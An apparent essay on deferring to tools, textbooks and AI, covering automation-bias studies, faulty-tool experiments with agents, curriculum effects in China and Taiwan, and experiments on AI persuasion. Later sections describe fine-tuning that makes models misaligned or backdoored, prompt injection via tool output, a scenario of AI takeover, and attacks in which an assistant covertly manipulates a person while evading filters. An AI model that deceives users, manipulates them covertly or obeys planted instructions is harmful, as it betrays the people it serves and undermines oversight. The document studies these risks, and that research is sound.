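Experts who reach the right answer on their own sometimes give it up after seeing a tool's wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin diseases, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, and physicians corrected 110 wrong answers while giving up 23 right ones. In the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the system was wrong, physicians kept their own answer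 31 times. They kept it in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited source supported the system, compared with 23 of the other 25. A careful reader would be inclined to trust a wrong answer that came with a real citation, but the physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so those already in doubt may have read the sources more generously.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* examined doctors training in breast imaging. In 19% of the cases that they classified correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, the trainees still changed the patient's management to fit that estimate.

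Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Physicians who could consult error-free AI advice scored 85% on six cases, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases where they appeared by about 24 percentage points.

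A warning tied to the particular case seems to work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave a similar task to 72 physicians trained in AI. Half of them also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing how three AI models from different families rated each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The traffic light acted as a second opinion, but it is less useful when the models share the chatbot's mistakes, as models often do.

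There is also evidence that people can be suitably suspicious of tools. In many breast-screening programmes, two readers examine each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that after a wrong first reading, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI system as when it was a person. The second readers, whose job was to check the first reading, were apparently more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI system as first reader (81% versus 85%), because the AI system raised more false alarms.

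### AI agents with faulty tools

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models a broken calculator and 300 short arithmetic problems. The calculator's answers had a wrong digit, size or sign, so for (2 + 3) × 5 it might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it. Accuracy fell as much as 47% below the best the models had achieved without a calculator. A one-line warning that the tool sometimes gives incorrect answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step, and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

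Those models are now obsolete, and language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps by calling tools such as a file system or a booking service. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six more recent models in this role and introduced one fault into most of the runs. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: the tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a parameter as if somebody had renamed it. In the fourth, silent kind, the tool appeared to work but returned a wrong result, such as a number off by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing. Another model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

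| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Returned an error message | 91% |
| Returned a wrong value without an error message | 59% |
| Worked correctly | 27% |

The last row matters because an agent that often complains about correct results will sometimes complain about a wrong one by chance. If these chance complaints are equally common with and without a fault, the agents noticed only about 44% of the silent faults, since 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.27 ≈ 0.59. On the same assumption, they noticed 88% of the faults that came with a message. These figures are approximate because the judging model's labels matched a human's on 86% of a sample.

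Kraishan also instructed two models to check after every call whether the result was as expected, but this barely changed how often they detected silent faults (60% with the instruction, 61% without). Sun and colleagues' warning had worked much better, perhaps because their models had only one result to judge, whereas Kraishan's agents had to spot the fault while carrying out a plan. Versions of the models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than ordinary versions from the same families, though they changed their next step more often. None of the six models is among the strongest at the end of 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

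Kraishan describes a similar result from a test called ToolMaze, in which agents recovered least often from faults that gave no explicit signal. For execution errors, which do give a signal, a training method called PALADIN raised the recovery rate from 24% to 90%.

A tool can also return text containing instructions that an attacker planted to make the agent do something its user never asked for. Kraishan's detection rates can't be applied to this case, because nobody chose the altered values to deceive the agent, while an attacker can choose the wording and the moment, and can keep trying. If an agent has a 1% chance of obeying a planted instruction on each attempt, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 63%.

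### Where does an independent estimate come from?

Some errors disappear without anyone noticing them. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63% of the time, and a run with a silent wrong value matched a fault-free run 60% of the time. The agents did almost as well as usual because the fault occurred only once and the tool worked normally afterwards. (A wrong value that the agent merely reported to its user would not show up in this measure.)

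Anyone who wants to remove a tool's recurring bias must first notice it, which requires an estimate from another source. Suppose a shopkeeper guesses each total before looking at the till. The guesses are right on average, with a standard deviation of €10, and the till always adds €2 too much. A single comparison can't reveal the error. Over 100 purchases, the average gap between till and guess has a standard deviation of 10/√100 = €1, so a gap of €2 begins to stand out. Over 400 purchases, it is four standard deviations. But if months of looking at the till have raised the shopkeeper's guesses by €1.50, the gap shrinks to 50 cents, and it takes 1,600 purchases to reach even two standard deviations. Glickman and Sharot observed this kind of drift in people's own judgements towards those of a biased network.

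The estimate used to check a tool also has to be good. LaCour and colleagues asked their students to simplify −5.25², which is −27.5625 because the minus sign applies after squaring. Only 16 of 242 students got it right. Most typed 5.25 × 5.25 and gave a positive answer, so a calculator that handled the sign correctly would have seemed wrong to them.

Unfortunately, people most need tools for questions they estimate poorly themselves. The students caught far fewer errors in division than in subtraction, and Jones and colleagues' participants gave way most easily when they were least sure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that users defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to check.

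This makes Dai's argument about recovery stronger for some subjects than for others. A student misled by a relativity textbook can find out from an experiment, another book or the answer to an exam question. Someone whose view of organ allocation rests on a biased source may never receive such feedback. They are more like the participants in Jones and colleagues' study who never saw the correct answers and trusted a source no less after it had been wrong four times in a row.

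The experiments mostly tested people working alone for a short time, while much real deliberation takes place among many people over years. Only 7% of the students in Study 1 suspected the wrong quotient. But if 50 people use the same faulty tool and each independently has a 7% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of them does is 97%. That person can warn the others, as Nicely did after comparing a Pentium with an older computer. The calculation fails if none of the 50 has any way to judge the answer, or if they all learned what to expect from the same tool. It also assumes that everyone receives the same wrong answer. If an adversary gives it to only one of them, the chance that anyone notices is only 7%.

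## Does a textbook change what its reader would have concluded?

A book with no errors for its readers to notice can still influence them. Dai defended such books in the thread under *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda*. He argued that, with enough time, the reader of a relativity textbook would reproduce its contents on their own, which would mean the book only saves time.

A textbook leads its reader to the conclusions they would have reached without it only if the subject is convergent, meaning that people who start from different places and think carefully reach the same conclusions. The book also has to be free of slant, so that it includes and stresses roughly what the reader would have found through their own research.

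Relativity is largely convergent. Lorentz, Poincaré and Einstein all arrived at the same equations for how measurements of length and time differ between moving observers, although they disagreed about what the equations meant. A reader working alone would need laboratories and probably several lifetimes, so "enough time" has to include both. But there is little doubt that such a reader would reach the same equations.

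People who can't follow the equations of relativity can still see that they work. Clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, as relativity predicts, and without a correction, errors in position would grow by roughly ten kilometres a day. Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, calls a success that non-experts can recognise a litmus test. Some fields have their own, such as aeronautical engineering, where the test is that planes rarely crash. For other fields, the test is success in a field that depends on them, as nuclear engineering depends on theoretical physics. Philosophers who doubt that anyone can identify moral experts often point out that ethics has no such test.

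### Books as stand-ins for the reader

Nguyen also discusses the idea that your thinking remains your own when you rely on someone else if that person reasons as you would. In Michael Swanwick's novel *Stations of the Tide*, a busy bureaucrat sends out mental copies of himself to work on several tasks at once. Nguyen imagines copies that return with only their conclusions. Relying on those conclusions seems no worse than relying on one you reached ten years ago for reasons you have since forgotten.

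The time-saving defence treats the author of a textbook as such a copy. Almost any competent physicist will do for relativity, because they would all come back with the same equations. But the choice of copy matters in ethics, because the Anna who works in a hospice and the Anna who studies economic growth would come back with different answers.

Sometimes you want a stand-in who reasons differently from you. Nguyen, who is bad at accounting, trusts an accountant because the accountant doesn't think like him. Most students are in the same position with relativity, since they would never have worked it out themselves. Their reason to trust the textbook is that physicists are reliable about physics, and that reason would hold even if the book had completely changed what they would have concluded.

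### Taking someone's word on a moral question

Philosophers disagree about whether people should rely on others this way in ethics. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, starts with a friend who tells you that animals can suffer. You can simply believe her. But if she tells you that eating them is wrong and gives no reason, it seems odd to adopt that view just because she holds it, even if she is right.

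Hills explains the oddity by distinguishing knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. Someone who understands why can follow an explanation, put it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, identify the reasons for a conclusion, and do both in similar cases. People acquire these abilities mainly through practice. The abilities also affect the moral worth of what people do. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody said it was right has done the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

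If Hills is correct, an ethics book could contain exactly the verdicts its reader would have reached after ten years of thought and still not replace that thought. A reader who had memorised the verdicts would answer the book's questions the same way as one who had done the thinking, but would have no basis for answering a new question.

David Enoch defends deference in *Moral Deference* (2014) by arguing that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Suppose you are right about a certain kind of question seven times in ten and your friend is right nine times in ten. Following your own judgement then triples the risk of wrongdoing, from 10% to 30%, and other people usually suffer from the mistakes. Enoch concludes that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes required, and even admirable.

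Hills and Enoch disagree less than they seem to. Hills accepts that some people should defer, and cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Peter should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist. Hills regards such deference as less than ideal, but not wrong. Enoch is mainly concerned with what to do now, whereas Hills is also concerned with what kind of judge a person becomes. My friend's advice may be the best guide to the decision I face now, but if I follow it every time, I may not get any better at making such decisions myself.

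Enoch's argument is harder to apply than the example suggests, because somebody has to know that the friend is right nine times in ten. Without an independent test, people can judge her record only by the moral views they already hold. Hills replies to a similar worry that we don't need an expert on everything, only someone with the right experience and good judgement on the question at hand. This reply helps in Peter's case, since he could have noticed that the women had seen far more sexism than he had. It helps less with questions like how to weigh relief of suffering against long-run progress, where people disagree about which experience is relevant.

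Most ethics textbooks avoid part of the problem by giving arguments that readers can judge for themselves, but the author still decides which arguments to include. The same is true of a machine that advises people on ethics, which O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) examine in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*. One proposal is that the assistant should collect arguments that fit the user's existing values, both for and against each option. O'Neill and colleagues warn that outside influences on such assistants are inescapable, and that users may adopt beliefs without adequate reasons.

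### A misleading book without a false sentence

Suppose that 100 studies have tested a claim, and half of them favour it. A textbook cites 20 of them, 15 in favour and 5 against, and describes each one accurately. The reader starts with no opinion and treats each study as independent evidence of strength 2 to 1, so a favourable study doubles the odds that the claim is true and an unfavourable one halves them. The 5 unfavourable studies cancel 5 of the favourable ones, which leaves 10 doublings:

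2¹⁵ / 2⁵ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

The reader ends up at 1,024 to 1 in favour, whereas the full record of 100 studies would have left the odds even, since its 50 doublings and 50 halvings cancel out. A fact-checker would find no errors in the book. A random draw of 20 studies would include 15 or more favourable ones only about 1% of the time, but readers can't calculate this without knowing how the other 80 turned out.

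More reading corrects the error slowly. The 80 studies that the book left out include 35 in favour and 45 against. If the reader goes through them in random order, the odds will typically still be about 32 to 1 in favour after 40 of them, and will return to even only after all 80. Setting the book aside and starting again is quicker. A reader who ignores it and draws 20 studies from the full 100 will usually end up between 16 to 1 for and 16 to 1 against.

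A reader who knew how the author selected the studies could correct for the selection at once, like the judge who understands the prosecutor's investigation. If the author always cites 15 favourable and 5 unfavourable studies whenever there are enough of each, the reader learns almost nothing about the claim from the count. Without knowing the author's selection rule, even a reader who reasons perfectly about each study will misjudge the evidence for the claim.

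In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues traced 74 trials of antidepressants that drug companies had registered with the US regulator. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in journals and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have counted 48 successes and 3 failures, and even with unlimited time could not have recovered the full record from the journals.

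### What happened when China changed its textbooks

If textbooks only save time, people who learn from rival books should eventually agree. Governments sometimes test this unintentionally when they change school textbooks.

Between 2004 and 2010, every Chinese province except Shanghai introduced new high school politics textbooks. The government's stated aims included giving students "a correct worldview". The new books had more on elections and the rule of law, and treated markets less favourably. The word "election" appeared 120 times, up from 2, and "market economy" appeared 67 times, down from 208. In 2013, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,954 undergraduates at Peking University, about two-thirds of whom had used the new books (*Curriculum and Ideology*, 2017).

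A simple comparison of the two groups would have been misleading, because those who used the new books were younger and came from different provinces. But provinces switched in different years, and always for a whole entering class at once. Take a province that switched in 2008 and another that switched in 2010. Between the classes that entered in 2007 and 2008, only the first province changed its books. If trust in officials rises by more there than in the second province, the books are a likely cause of the excess. Cantoni and colleagues applied this reasoning to all the provinces together:

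attitude = class effect + province effect + β × (new books) + individual variation

The class effect accounts for whatever changed across the country from one class to the next, and the province effect for lasting differences between provinces. β then measures the effect of the books, unless something else also affected one class in a province but not the class a year older. The attitudes jumped with the first class to use the new books and showed almost no trend before it.

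| Attitude | Change with the new books |
|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | +0.25 standard deviations |
| Belief that officials are honest and public-spirited | +0.16 standard deviations |
| Belief that China is democratic | +0.21 standard deviations |
| Scepticism about free markets | +8.7 percentage points |
| Chinese ethnic and national identity | No reliable change |
| Support for protecting the environment | No reliable change |

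The estimate for the environment was even in the opposite direction from the one the government wanted. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general didn't change, so the books had not simply made students more trusting. On the yes-or-no market question, one school subject shifted answers by 8.7 points. That is a total variation distance of 0.087, more than four times the change from 50/50 to 52/48.

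Students may have learned which answers to give without changing their views. Cantoni and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the survey was confidential, the questions did not resemble exam questions, and the answers covered the whole scale. They also acknowledge that some of the change may reflect new facts. Students who had used the new books were more likely to know that certain elections existed, and someone who learns of an election may reasonably come to think the country is more democratic. Whether the books informed or misled students depends partly on what the books left out, which a survey of attitudes can't measure.

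The students had left school one to four years earlier, and the effect was not limited to the youngest of them. So it lasted into university, where they had met other books and people. The survey can't show whether it lasted longer, or whether it was as large among students elsewhere.

### Do readers of rival books end up agreeing?

A study from Taiwan followed readers for longer. New schoolbooks introduced there in 1997 presented Taiwan's history as a subject of its own instead of a small part of China's. Because of the school calendar, children born in September 1984 were the first to use them, while those born in August used the old ones. Chen, Lin and Yang (2022), in *Curriculum and National Identity*, compared people born before and after that cutoff. The new books added about 18 percentage points to the 61% who, at ages 18 to 23, called themselves only Taiwanese rather than both Taiwanese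 and Chinese. The effect appeared only among students on the academic track, who had probably studied the books harder.

By ages 24 to 33, the gap had disappeared. Readers of the new books had kept their view, and readers of the old ones had come to share it as Taiwanese identity became more common throughout society. The new books seem to have brought their readers early to a view that the others reached anyway. But this doesn't show that careful thought leads to that view, because if public opinion had moved the other way, readers of the new books might have changed instead.

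Evolution should be a better case for the defence, because the science is settled. *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Arold, 2022) uses changes in US state science standards between 2000 and 2009, when 22 states expanded their coverage of evolution and 15 reduced it. Comprehensive coverage, compared with none, raised the share of students who accepted evolution as adults by 33 percentage points, according to Arold's summary in Education Next (2022). It also made students more likely to work in the life sciences, but had no effect on their religious or political attitudes.

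Such effects are often compared by their persuasion rate: of the people who would not otherwise have held a view, the share who adopt it because of the message. In Taiwan, 39% of those who used the old books did not identify as only Taiwanese, so a gain of 18 points gives a rate of 18/39, or about 46%. For evolution the rate was 79%. In China the median across attitudes was 8%, which is still at the upper end of one estimate for the effect of Fox News on voters (3 to 8%).

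So even in a convergent subject, many people who had the thinner course did not catch up. Dai's claim about a reader with enough time could still be true, but such a reader is very unlike an ordinary adult, who has a job and little reason to reopen a question from school. A biology textbook can greatly change what actual readers conclude even if it doesn't change what an ideal reader would conclude. In biology the change is welcome because there is independent evidence that the book is right. A moral textbook could have just as large an effect without anyone being able to tell whether it was an improvement.

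### Writing assistants with an opinion

Readers of a textbook know that they are taking in somebody else's words, but the line between one's own words and another's is less clear for people who write with software that suggests how to continue. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others received suggestions from a language model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

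Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this to political questions such as the death penalty, in two experiments with 2,582 participants. People's opinions again moved towards the assistant's. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. The assistant also influenced people more than similar suggestions that they read as a fixed text. That is a reason to think the effect depends partly on composing the argument, not only on seeing it.

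These assistants did more than save typing, because they made the same case to everyone instead of suggesting what each user was about to write anyway. The experiments measured opinions soon after the writing, so they don't show whether users' opinions later shifted back. Someone who writes with the same assistant every day may never have a long enough break from it to find out whether theirs would.

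### When the reader is an AI model

AI developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, then often fine-tune them by training further on a smaller, specialised set. Fine-tuning resembles giving the model a textbook, and researchers have found that it can change how the model responds on subjects far from the one the textbook covers.

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for and was not told about. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they report that the resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model practically never did. A version that *Nature* published in 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in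 some models.

The most informative experiment was a control in which the code was just as insecure, but the users in the examples asked for it, explaining that they needed it for a computer security class. Models fine-tuned on these examples did not become misaligned. So the misalignment came from examples in which an assistant secretly gives its users something harmful, not from the insecure code itself. In another experiment, the examples contained insecure code only when a certain phrase was present. The model then misbehaved mainly when that phrase appeared, so the training had created a hidden trigger.

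The effect was much weaker in some other models, and the 20% figure comes from questions the researchers chose for bringing it out. Researchers at OpenAI later found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely removed it.

Training material can have such effects without being harmful in itself. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. In other conversations, the model then behaved as though it were the nineteenth century, for instance by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They also fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and none was enough on its own to identify him, but the model adopted Hitler's persona. A reviewer who approved the facts one by one would have missed that together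 they described Hitler, just as a fact-checker would pass every sentence of the slanted textbook.

### Learning from numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and about 60% of the time afterwards. In another experiment the teacher was a misaligned model, and the researchers also filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

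The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started out as the same model. A simplified case shows why. Suppose a model is a list of adjustable numbers θ, and its output for an input x is the product θ·x. The student is still at θ, while the teacher has moved to θ + Δ, where Δ includes the love of owls. On any input, the teacher's output exceeds the student's by Δ·x. One small training step of size η, which reduces this gap, changes the student by η(Δ·x)x. The part of the change that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

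η(Δ·x)²

A square is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher in that direction, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result for real networks if the step is small enough and the two models started the same. If they started different, matching the teacher's numbers may not bring the student closer to the teacher's other traits.

This is one way training on a text differs from reading it. A person who reads a sentence can doubt it, look for the author's motive or remember it as only the author's belief. Ordinary training has no separate step for this. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the text more probable, which can also change any other behaviour that depends on those parameters. When Cloud and colleagues instead put the number sequences in a model's prompt, leaving its parameters unchanged, the preference for owls did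 not carry over.

The difference isn't absolute. Nikita Afonin and colleagues later obtained broadly misaligned answers from some models by putting dozens of flawed examples in the prompt, without any training. People also absorb things from what they read without deciding to, as the users of the opinionated writing assistants did. But a person who reads a bad book usually keeps their habits of doubt, whereas fine-tuning can change whatever the model would have used to question the material.

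### When a book only saves time

The defence works best for readers who will go on to use the subject and meet people who learned it from other books. Someone who reads only one book on organ allocation gets no such correction. If that book also determines what they read next, more time may only take them further in the same direction.

Readers can test the defence on themselves by reading the best book from the other side. If their view doesn't change, the first book may only have saved them time. If it does, they should ask what they would have thought had they read the two in the opposite order. Developers can run this test directly on a language model by training copies of it on rival datasets and comparing how the copies behave, including on subjects that neither dataset mentions.

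## Can an agent tell manipulation from honest argument?

In the thread under *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, Dai warned that superintelligent AIs might exploit mistakes in a reader's thinking that nobody can exploit today. People's long experience with textbooks covers only human authors, who can't predict their readers much better than the readers can predict themselves. That experience may be as poor a guide to a far better persuader as tests on random numbers were to how the Pentium would divide 4.999999.

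Christiano and Dai returned to the problem in 2021. Christiano had published a story in which AI systems take over factories, finance and defence, every report looks good, and people lose control of the world. Dai asked why the people in the story had not gone collectively insane long before, since governments, political parties and individuals would be aiming AI-written propaganda at one another.

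Christiano answered that most people in such a world would never see hostile messages. Nobody has to read what strangers send them, and software would examine most messages first and explain their intended effect. Senders might also have to pay a deposit or accept legal liability for any harm. He compared the problem to cybersecurity. It did not seem especially hard to him in principle, though civilisation might still be unable to cope with it.

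Dai then described an attack in which someone tells an AI assistant to talk to Christiano, for years if necessary, until he adopts some ideology or moral theory and starts spreading it to his friends. The assistant must also avoid setting off his filters. What could the software tell Christiano that would distinguish this from a normal conversation about ethics?

Dai suggested a filter that would predict what he would say if nobody had tampered with him and flag everything else, but he found the idea alarming. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and the filter would treat any surprising change as a sign of tampering. Dai's assistant might warn him that voicing a new opinion could get him blocked. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted. The filters would also be hard to improve, because a sincere proposal for a better one could look like part of an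 attack.

### Recognising a message that was built to persuade

Christiano had in mind a different design, in which the defender judges a message by its likely effects rather than by whether its sender is still trustworthy. To manipulate someone, an attacker has to predict how that person will respond to various messages, and a defender with the same ability can make the same predictions. Christiano therefore concluded that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as composing it. The defender can then explain the error if the message relies on a false claim, or help the person stick to their policy on threats if it contains one.

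He also gave a more formal argument. Let X be the judgement a person would reach after ideal deliberation, X′ the judgement they actually reach, and X″ their AI assistant's best estimate of X after seeing X′. An attacker sends a message M to distort X′, hoping that this will shift X″. Let A be everything the attacker knows. If the assistant knows all of this too, including that the attacker sent M, then

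E[X″ | A] = E[ E[X | A, M, X′] | A ] = E[X | A]

The attacker's forecast of the assistant's estimate is therefore the same as the attacker's own estimate of X, whichever message it sends, so the attacker can't push the assistant in a direction it can predict.

Suppose Anna's ideal judgement on some question is equally likely to be yes or no, and her actual answer matches it 80% of the time. If she would answer no, the attacker's message has a 50% chance of changing her answer to yes.

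| | Anna says yes | Estimate after a yes | Estimate after a no | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Message, assistant unaware of it | 75% | 80% | 20% | 65% |
| Message, assistant knows its effect | 75% | 60% | 20% | 50% |

The estimates are the assistant's probabilities that Anna's ideal judgement is yes. An assistant that knows what the message does gives less weight to a yes, and its average estimate stays at 50%.

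This protection is limited because it covers only the average. Anna's answer has become less informative, as Christiano noted, so the assistant's best guess is now right 65% of the time instead of 80%. The attacker may also get what it wants without moving the average. If the assistant acts on a yes whenever it is at least 60% sure, it will now act 75% of the time instead of 50%. The prosecutor who designs his own investigation gets more convictions from a rational judge in the same way.

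Christiano listed further gaps. Nobody has defined ideal deliberation, so X is not well defined. An assistant that keeps people in control should do more than treat their opinions as evidence. The attacker may also know things about other people that the assistant does not.

Dai's main objection was that the attack might look like an ordinary discussion of philosophy. It might well lead to a false conclusion, but neither Christiano nor his assistant could find the error unless somebody had worked out which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth. This objection seems right. A defender as skilled as the attacker can predict how far a message will move its reader, but an excellent argument also moves people. To call the effect manipulation, the defender has to judge whether the message should persuade the reader, and moral philosophy may offer no independent test of that.

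### Sending the better of two drafts

Christiano described a simple version of Dai's attack to make it more precise. The attacker's AI drafts a few things a person might naturally say and sends whichever moves the reader furthest towards the attacker's conclusion. An honest person could have written each message. The attacker has the same kind of freedom as a hostile solver that picks among correct answers. With two drafts per message, the attacker has one bit of choice each time.

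Suppose the pull of natural drafts towards the conclusion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who always sends the stronger of two drafts gains an average of 1/√π ≈ 0.56 per message over the natural average. After n messages the attacker has gained about 0.56n, while chance would produce a deviation of about √n. The gain is twice that deviation when 0.56n = 2√n, which takes about 13 messages. An honest writer would be that far above average only about 2% of the time, so a defender who knows the natural average has good reason to be suspicious by then.

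A more patient attacker can do more damage before anyone notices. If it sends the stronger draft only half the time and otherwise picks at random, it gains 0.28 per message. The bias then takes about 50 messages to reach two standard errors, and by then the total push is about 14 instead of 7. This assumes that the reader keeps every small push, but a reader who regularly rechecks old conclusions will undo much of the total, as with a tool's small biases.

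A defender who doesn't know the natural average is in a much worse position. Messages that average 0.56 above zero might come from an attacker choosing the stronger of two drafts on an evenly balanced question, or equally from an honest writer on a question where the case for the conclusion is good. Another thousand messages would measure the average more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. The spread of the messages is another clue, because the stronger of two drafts has a standard deviation of 0.83, compared with 1 for a single draft. But a defender would need about 80 messages to detect this difference, and would have to know how much honest messages on the subject vary.

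Christiano accepted that a defender as capable as the attacker can tell which of two drafts is more persuasive, but never sees the draft the attacker discarded. He thought this could matter only if the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and you and your AI do not, or if you want other people to take part in the decision. Otherwise, the defender could write its own drafts and measure how persuasive they are on average.

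These exceptions cover a great deal, because much of what people learn about ethics comes from others who have had experiences they haven't. For example, women tell Peter which of the men he knows are sexist. An assistant that could predict what honest women would tell Peter would already know what he needs to learn from them.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) included a version of this attack in an experiment on political opinions. They had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side of a political issue, with 707 issues in all. In some conversations, another model compared at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. If the scoring were perfect and the drafts varied, the best of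 12 would be about 1.6 standard deviations more persuasive than the average draft.

Choosing between drafts produced a modest gain. On a 100-point scale of agreement, it added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models. For models from leading developers, it added about 0.6 points on average, with no gain in one of two studies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. They also note that all the drafts in a conversation followed the same instructions, so an attacker who varied the instructions as well could probably gain more.

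The conversations themselves had a much larger effect, moving people by about 9 points compared with a control group. They lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Personal information about the participants added less than half a point to the models' persuasiveness. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked best. According to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI also have sizable effects on political behaviour.

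More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive settings, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A filter that removed every false claim might therefore leave most of the persuasive effect.

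Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested more directly whether people are harder to mislead than to inform. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI system that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows how far belief moved on a 0-to-100 scale in the three experiments that used GPT-4o.

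| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The first two versions misled people about as effectively as they informed them. Participants considered the misleading AI no more biased than the honest one and rated its arguments stronger, though across all four experiments the honest AI received slightly better ratings. There were some signs that truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. People were also much more willing to share posts that rejected a theory after an honest conversation than posts that supported one after a misleading conversation.

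Telling the model to be accurate cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds, partly because the model refused to argue for the theory in 15% of cases. Some of the effect remained because a model can mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to mention. In the fourth experiment, which allowed the AI to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

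The corrections that followed support Christiano's claim about equal skill, at least on factual questions. Participants who had heard arguments for a theory learned that the AI had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, rose to 99% after the misleading conversation, and dropped to 10% after the correction. But the correcting copy had information about which side was wrong and specific false claims to rebut, and it would have neither in Dai's philosophical conversation.

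### Do people notice covert persuasion?

In most of these experiments the AI argued openly for one side. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to what Dai feared. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks as they would any other. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

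This shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for a basic income. A single openly persuasive conversation with another group at the end shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Even after the researchers added platform features that encouraged economic topics, 40% of the users with the secretly instructed chatbot never saw a basic income mentioned. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the topic saw more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. There was also no clear sign in the weekly surveys that the effect grew over time.

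Users rated the chatbot with secret instructions only 0.13 standard deviations higher on whether it was trying to persuade them, while the openly persuasive conversation raised this rating by 1.55 standard deviations. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, someone guessing from a single user's rating whether the chatbot had secret instructions would be right about 53% of the time, compared with about 78% for the open conversation. Individual users could therefore hardly tell, although the difference was clear in a sample of two thousand.

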